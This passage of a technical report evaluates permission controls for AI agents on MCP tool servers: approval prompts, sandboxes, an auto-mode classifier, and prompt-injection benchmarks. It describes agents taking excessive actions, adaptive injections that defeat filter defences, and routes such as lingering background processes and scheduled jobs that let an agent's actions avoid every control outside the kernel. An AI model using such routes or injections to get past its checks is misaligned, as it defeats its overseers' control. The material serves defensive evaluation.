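The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. The time they saved compared with approving everything was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups are not perfectly comparable.

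Yan's participants may have refused more than Anthropic's testers because they saw plain-language descriptions and at most 18 prompts. The requests were also quite different, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much the wording mattered.

### Fewer prompts through sandboxes and automatic approval

If a sandbox limits what a command can do, the host can let the command run without asking the user. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. It did not say how many people or sessions this covered, or how it chose the baseline. The figure is also weak evidence about tool servers, which run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

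Auto mode goes further and gives the decision to a model. Reads and edits inside the project skip review, as do calls that the user's narrower rules allow. A classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and calls to external tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, for the same reason that Shavit withheld them from his reviewer. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

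Anthropic measured the false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and the misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far:

| Classifier | Harmless calls blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the interruptions but lets more bad actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions (95% Wilson interval, about 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

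A false block creates little work for the user, because the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and usually tries another route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that it missed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and it acknowledged in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Unlike a sandbox, auto mode also sets no limit that holds regardless of how the agent behaves.

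A host can also ask for approval only when a call would have particular effects. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, which required an average of 0.75 prompts each. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show how well people would answer the prompts.

### A session of 100 tool calls

If an agent makes *n* calls, a share *q* of them trigger a prompt, and each answer takes *t* seconds, the user spends

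*T* = *n* × *q* × *t*

seconds answering. Yan's results give two rough values for *t*. Participants who judged every action spent 142.1 / 18 ≈ 7.9 seconds on each, and those who received only the model's referrals spent 120.0 / 10 = 12 seconds.

The last column of the table uses the refusal rates from Anthropic's testers. It assumes that one of the 100 calls is dangerous, that its position is random, and that people refuse 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

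| Regime | Prompts | Time spent answering | Chance that the user stops the dangerous call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 100 | 13 to 20 minutes | (17% + 5%) / 2 = 11% |
| Ask once per session | 1 | 8 to 12 seconds | None, once the user has approved |
| Ask only outside the sandbox | 16 | 2 to 3 minutes | 17% if the call triggers a prompt, otherwise none |

"Ask once" here means a single dialog that covers all later calls. A host that asked once for each of ten tools would show ten prompts, which would take up to two minutes. The estimate of 16 prompts depends on Anthropic's 84% reduction applying to tool servers, which nobody has shown. "Ask every time" is stricter than Claude Code's manual mode, which lets the agent read files without asking.

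These times don't include the wait for an absent user, which can be the longest delay. An eight-second decision can take an hour if the agent stops for approval while the user is at lunch. The last column leaves out what the sandbox itself blocks, and that blocking is the main reason to prefer the third regime. Even the best human figure in the table is only 17%, so the main benefit of fewer prompts is the time saved, and the protection has to come from the limits on the server.

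### Who writes the rules and who repairs them

Four parties share the policy work:

| Party | Work at the start | Work after a server update |
|---|---|---|
| Server's author | Declares capabilities, defines scopes | Revises the manifest |
| Host's vendor | Sets default rules, designs the prompts | Usually none for a single server |
| Administrator | Chooses servers and tools for each group, writes rules on arguments | Reviews changed definitions, retests the rules |
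| User | Chooses directories, addresses and accounts, answers prompts | Approves new access or reports a failure |

Suppose a weather server's author releases a version that uses a different weather service and stores old forecasts on disk. The manifest already declares network access, but the sandbox blocks the new address until the user approves it. The manifest doesn't declare file writes, so under AgentBound the author has to publish a new one before the user can approve them. If the tool's description now mentions stored forecasts, a gateway that pins definitions withholds the tool until an administrator accepts the change. This small update then requires work from the author, the user and the administrator, and none of them can easily tell it from a takeover.

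Such changes are common. At the rate Kraishan found in the official registry, a company with 20 servers could expect about eight to have changed a description or a destination at least once. Someone has to review each revised manifest, even if drafting it takes little effort. Anthropic similarly describes sandboxing as "high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring.

Credentials need upkeep too. The security company Astrix analyzed 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, according to *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026). These credentials avoid OAuth's consent pages, but a stolen key keeps working until someone notices and replaces it.

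When a rule breaks a task, the quickest fix is often a much broader rule. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node.js program, which is nearly the same as permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it runs, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier that checks them.

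Some designs try to save work by learning rules from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing between a user who refuses one action and a user who refuses a whole approach. A user who refuses one command for deleting a folder probably doesn't want the agent to look for another way to delete it.

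A host's vendor can take over part of the work by supplying good defaults. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules for what to block and initially trusts only the repository the user is working in. Administrators can add their company's own services to the trusted list. Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Defaults that suit a company save it work, but it then relies on the vendor's judgement about what is dangerous.

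### What MCP builders report

Surveys of people who build or buy MCP software agree that security is a leading obstacle. Their sponsors all sell products that address it.

Zuplo (2026), which sells an MCP gateway, surveyed people from its own network and the wider MCP community in late 2025. Half the builders named security and access control as their top challenge, 38% of respondents said security concerns were blocking wider use, and 24% ran servers with no authentication. The sample was small, nearly 100 technical leaders according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*.

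Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) covers 100 senior technical leaders at large software companies, part of a survey of 300 across three industries. Security was the most common obstacle to adoption, chosen by 64%, while 40% chose cost. Two thirds said their company applied role-based permissions to MCP servers. The security team mainly managed security and compliance for MCP according to 37% of respondents, while 32% named the AI or data platform team and 23% the engineering team. Fewer than half of the companies had MCP servers in production, so some of these answers probably describe plans.

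Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* covers agents in general. Security was the most common barrier to scaling them (40%), and 45% of organisations struggled to make sure their tools were secure and ready for enterprise use. In the same research, 46% of teams at an earlier stage called security and compliance their top challenge with MCP.

These answers show what people worry about, but the published results do not include the hours anyone spends writing policies, reviewing updates or repairing blocked tasks.

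### Evidence on productivity

No controlled study appears to have measured how permissions on tool servers affect developers' productivity. Yan's experiment is the closest, but it excluded people who work in software, and its participants supervised a scripted agent for a few minutes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) measured decision time and workload while 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's actions through four interfaces. Like Yan's experiment, it studied how people approve requests, and the volunteers had no development work of their own to finish.

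Each of the available substitutes leaves out something important. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These users were not randomly assigned to auto mode, so the most active developers may have been the most likely to adopt it. The pull requests may also be smaller. Prompt counts, such as the ones behind the 84% reduction, exclude the time spent configuring the sandbox and fixing what it breaks.

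Benign utility doesn't measure how long a person needs to complete the tasks that an agent can't finish. Developers' own impressions of their speed are also unreliable. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced developers who believed they were working faster.

A direct test would give developers the same servers and similar work, assign the permission regimes at random, and measure the time until a reviewer accepts the result. It would have to count the hours spent on policies and repairs, and include some dangerous requests to see who catches them. It should run for weeks, because rules take time to write and may only save time later, and because developers pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them.

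## How far the security tests can be trusted

Restricting a tool server rarely fixes its flaws. In AgentBound's tests, the WeChat server was as vulnerable to SQL injection inside the sandbox as outside it. The restriction limits what an attacker can reach by exploiting a flaw.

The expected harm over some period can be written roughly as

*H* = *n* × *p* × *d*,

where *n* is the number of attack attempts, *p* the share that succeed and *d* the average damage per success. Repairing flaws in servers lowers *p*, and so does a gateway that blocks malicious calls. A narrow token may lower only *d*. An agent whose GitHub token covers one repository can still leak that repository, but not the others.

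The surveys of real servers count flaws but do not compare servers with and without access control. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks estimate *p*, but little of the evidence concerns *d*. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews five benchmarks and finds that four score attacks mainly with yes-or-no checks. Such a check gives the same score to an attack that leaks one address and an attack that leaks a whole mailbox, so a defence that cut the damage by nine tenths would not improve the score. The SSH-key test by Bühler and colleagues comes closer to grading damage because it distinguishes a server that can send the key away from one that can only read it.

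### Small and fixed sets of attacks

AgentBound's sandbox was tested on 14 public attack cases and one server that its developers wrote. AgentDojo has 629 cases, but they combine 97 tasks with only 27 attacker goals, and its standard attack is a template with fixed wording. All five benchmarks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* rely on such templates, which do not adapt to what the agent's tools return.

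A low attack success rate on a fixed test set may be due to the model rather than the defence. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence they tested with that model scored close to zero. Shavit's live pilot had the same problem. An attack success rate therefore means little without the same model's undefended rate for comparison.

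AgentDojo also has faults that distort its utility scores. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced its contents. No agent could complete this task, however well it resisted the attack.

Ma and colleagues describe two successors from 2026. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and its results suggest that AgentDojo's closed tasks understate how often attacks succeed and how often defences block legitimate work. DTap simulates more than fifty environments, modelled on products such as Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack. Its automated attacker focuses more on the agent program than on the defences an operator might add.

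### What zero successes permit

Several defences have scores of zero. Suppose a defence stops all of 200 independent attacks, each with the same probability *p* of success. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation. An attacker with a 1.5% success rate who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

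Benchmark cases are not independent, because they share tasks, goals and wording. Garby and colleagues saw no successful attacks in 231 runs of CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL's policies turned on. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 1.3%. But the runs came from only 16 banking tasks. If all runs of the same task had the same outcome, there would be 16 independent trials and the bound would be 17%. The correct bound is between these two figures. Shavit accounts for this dependence in his main results by resampling whole tasks, which usually gives wider intervals.

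A larger problem is that attackers choose their attacks. A fixed test estimates the average success rate of the injected texts it contains, whereas an attacker looks for the text most likely to succeed. That text can succeed almost every time even when the average is low.

PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected text, is an example. Ma and colleagues tested it on the 389 cases in AgentDojo's banking, chat and travel settings. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, so the formula would give a bound of 0.8%. After a language model rewrote the injections over six rounds, 28.0% of the attacks succeeded.

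An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Attack success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a patient attacker achieves. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have given 38% and a hundred 99%, so some targets evidently resist much better than others.

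The zero that Uppala reports for 200 tasks follows from the proxy's design, so the 1.5% bound does not apply to it. The remaining risk comes from what the design assumes or leaves out, such as attacks in which one agent hands work to another agent that has broader permissions.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get forbidden content from a model). Their automated attacks propose texts, score the results and revise the most promising ones. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

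Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Two of these mainly target prompt injection. One marks off parts of the text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Of four filter models, three let through more than 90% of attacks and PIGuard let through 71%. The attacker in these filter tests received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

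The twelve defences rely on prompts, training, filter models or a secret the attacker isn't supposed to know. None enforces fixed rules on tool calls, so the result doesn't apply directly to systems such as Progent and CaMeL. An attacker can change the injected text until a filter accepts it. A rule that allows payments to only two accounts doesn't depend on that text, so it blocks a payment to a third account however persuasive the injection is. To get past such rules, an adaptive attacker has to find a harmful call that they allow, mislead a model that writes them, use a route that avoids the check, or exploit a bug in the enforcement code.

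The tests by Ma and colleagues fit this distinction. Their attacker does not know which defence is in place. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results included:

| Defence | Method | Attack success, fixed wording | Attack success, rewritten injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter model | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter model | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
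| DRIFT | Rules for tool calls, plus a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Rewritten injections succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and in 7.7% with Progent. Some of the researchers also helped to develop ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, which is a possible conflict of interest, although they reported a poor result for PIGuard.

The gap was widest for requests that leave the action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. Against the three filter-based defences in the table, 46% to 54% of attacks on these requests succeeded. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT often allow only read-only tools for such requests. This keeps the agent safe but may also prevent it from doing what is on the list.

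Narisetty and colleagues, who did not develop Progent, tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, averaged over three runs, and an attack they designed to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point because they used a single attack template and did not try attacks that exploit access to the model's weights. The evidence that fixed rules withstand adaptive attackers is encouraging but much more limited than the evidence that filters fail against them.

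The success of adaptive attacks also depends on the target model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran automated attacks on 80 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The best method succeeded in 45.2% of cases against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5. Injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would need to optimise them on GPT-5 itself. But a stronger attacking model also wrote more effective injections, so better models help attackers as well as defenders.

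### Developers who test their own systems

Progent is one of the few defences that several groups have tested on AgentDojo, which allows a comparison:

| Tester | Agent's model | Attack | Success without a defence | Success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers | GPT-4o | Fixed | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B, banking tasks only | Fixed | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% | 4.2% |
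| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Rewritten | 52.4% | 7.7% |

Progent reduced attack success by a factor of about 40 in its developers' tests and by factors of six to eight in the other groups' tests. The gap doesn't prove bias, because the other groups used smaller models as agents, Progent relies on a model to draft its policies, and its developers had excluded two of the attacker's goals. Still, a company that plans to run Progent with an inexpensive model should expect results closer to those of the other groups.

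CaMeL also completed more tasks in its developers' tests than in an outside test. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers report that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Nikolaou and colleagues found that it completed about half, using a different model and no attacks. But outside testers have their own bias if they are promoting a competing system.

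### Policies written with the attacks in view

Whoever writes a policy for a test may already know which attacks it has to stop. This was the case with AgentBound's handwritten manifests for the practice servers and with the labels in the FIDES tests. Both sets of results show what a well-informed policy can achieve, but a company has to write its policy before it sees the attack.

Shavit's procedure avoids most of this. The model that drafts each plan gets no list of tools from the logged run, and nobody adjusts the policies using examples marked as attacks. Attack success with the full audit was 10.2% on the 21 development tasks and 3.3% on the 76 test tasks. Overfitting to the development tasks would normally make the rate higher on the test tasks, although 21 tasks are too few to rule it out.

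### Utility estimated from replayed runs

Shavit acknowledges that his replays overstate security and understate utility, because a live agent could adapt to a blocked call. He counts a task as completed only if the undefended agent completed it and the audit did not interfere, so his utility estimate cannot exceed the undefended agent's 67.1%. Live runs can exceed that figure. For example, repeating the user's prompt raised utility to 82.9% on the same 76 tasks.

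Another comparison suggests how large the error might be. A replayed list of permitted tools had an estimated utility of 60.1%, while AgentDojo's tool filter, which also restricts the agent to tools that a model selected based on the request, reached 69.7% in live runs. Some of the gap may come from the replay and some from the two models' different selections. Only live runs of the audit could show how much each contributes.

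### Actions that avoid the check

An attack success rate on AgentDojo covers only simulated tool calls. A real agent can also start processes and open network connections, which a control may never detect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the operating system's kernel. Its software runs 15 fixed actions through a real agent program, then compares the control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel.

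One arrangement combined the agent program's permission checks with a gateway from Microsoft's toolkit. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. These included direct network connections, file writes and access to credentials. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. On this workload, the two together would have missed only one action, a network message of a type that ActPlane does not cover.

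According to the researchers' analysis, five of the 15 routes avoid every control outside the kernel, so adding another gateway would not cover them. These routes include background processes that keep running after a tool call ends and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. However, the experiment used only four of the 15 routes, and the researchers inferred the outcomes for the rest from the designs. The study also measures only whether a control evaluated an action, not whether it made the right decision.

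### Flaws in the enforcement software

Enforcement code has bugs like any other software. The flaws in this table all have fixes:

| Component | Class of error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filesystem server | Faulty path comparison and handling of symbolic links | Access outside the permitted directories |
| Anthropic's Git server | Missing path check | Access outside the chosen repository |
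| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Wrong handling of an empty list of allowed domains | The network could stay open |
| `mcp-remote`, a proxy that connects local clients to remote servers | Unchecked input from the remote server in a system command | A malicious server could run code on the user's machine |

The CVE list records the filesystem flaws as CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110 and the proxy flaw as CVE-2025-6514. A prompt-injection benchmark would probably have missed these flaws, because it tests whether an agent makes a forbidden call, not whether the enforcement code handles unusual paths and settings correctly. Finding such errors takes code review and tests with malformed input.

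Software without bugs can still fail to protect anything if someone configures it wrongly. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Defaults can make such mistakes more likely. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

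Toyoda and colleagues guard against this with a simple check. Before each run, their software attempts an action that the policy must block, and the run starts only if the control blocks the action and records the refusal. The software also uses the kernel sensor to confirm that actions the control reports as blocked did not happen. An operator could run a test like the first one after every change to a sandbox or gateway, for example by trying to open a forbidden test file.

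### Evidence from real use

The published evaluations of AgentBound, Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and ToolFence use benchmarks and test servers, and do not compare real incidents before and after an organisation adopted the system. Shavit had access to internal logs of MCP traffic, but the logs covered a single endpoint and shared client addresses, so they varied too little to test his audit. Anthropic's figures for auto mode use real tool calls, but they concern a classifier and the company's own employees. The cases in the NSA's assessment show that certain attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

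Even if an organisation published a comparison of incidents before and after it introduced enforcement, the results would be hard to interpret. A new gateway usually brings better logs, so recorded attacks may rise even if fewer succeed. The organisation may also switch during the same period to a model that better resists injections. Serious incidents are probably rare at any one company. A company that averages two a year has a 14% chance of a year with none, so one year without incidents after installing a sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox worked. A convincing study would have to pool data from many organisations that introduce enforcement at different times and keep the same logs throughout.
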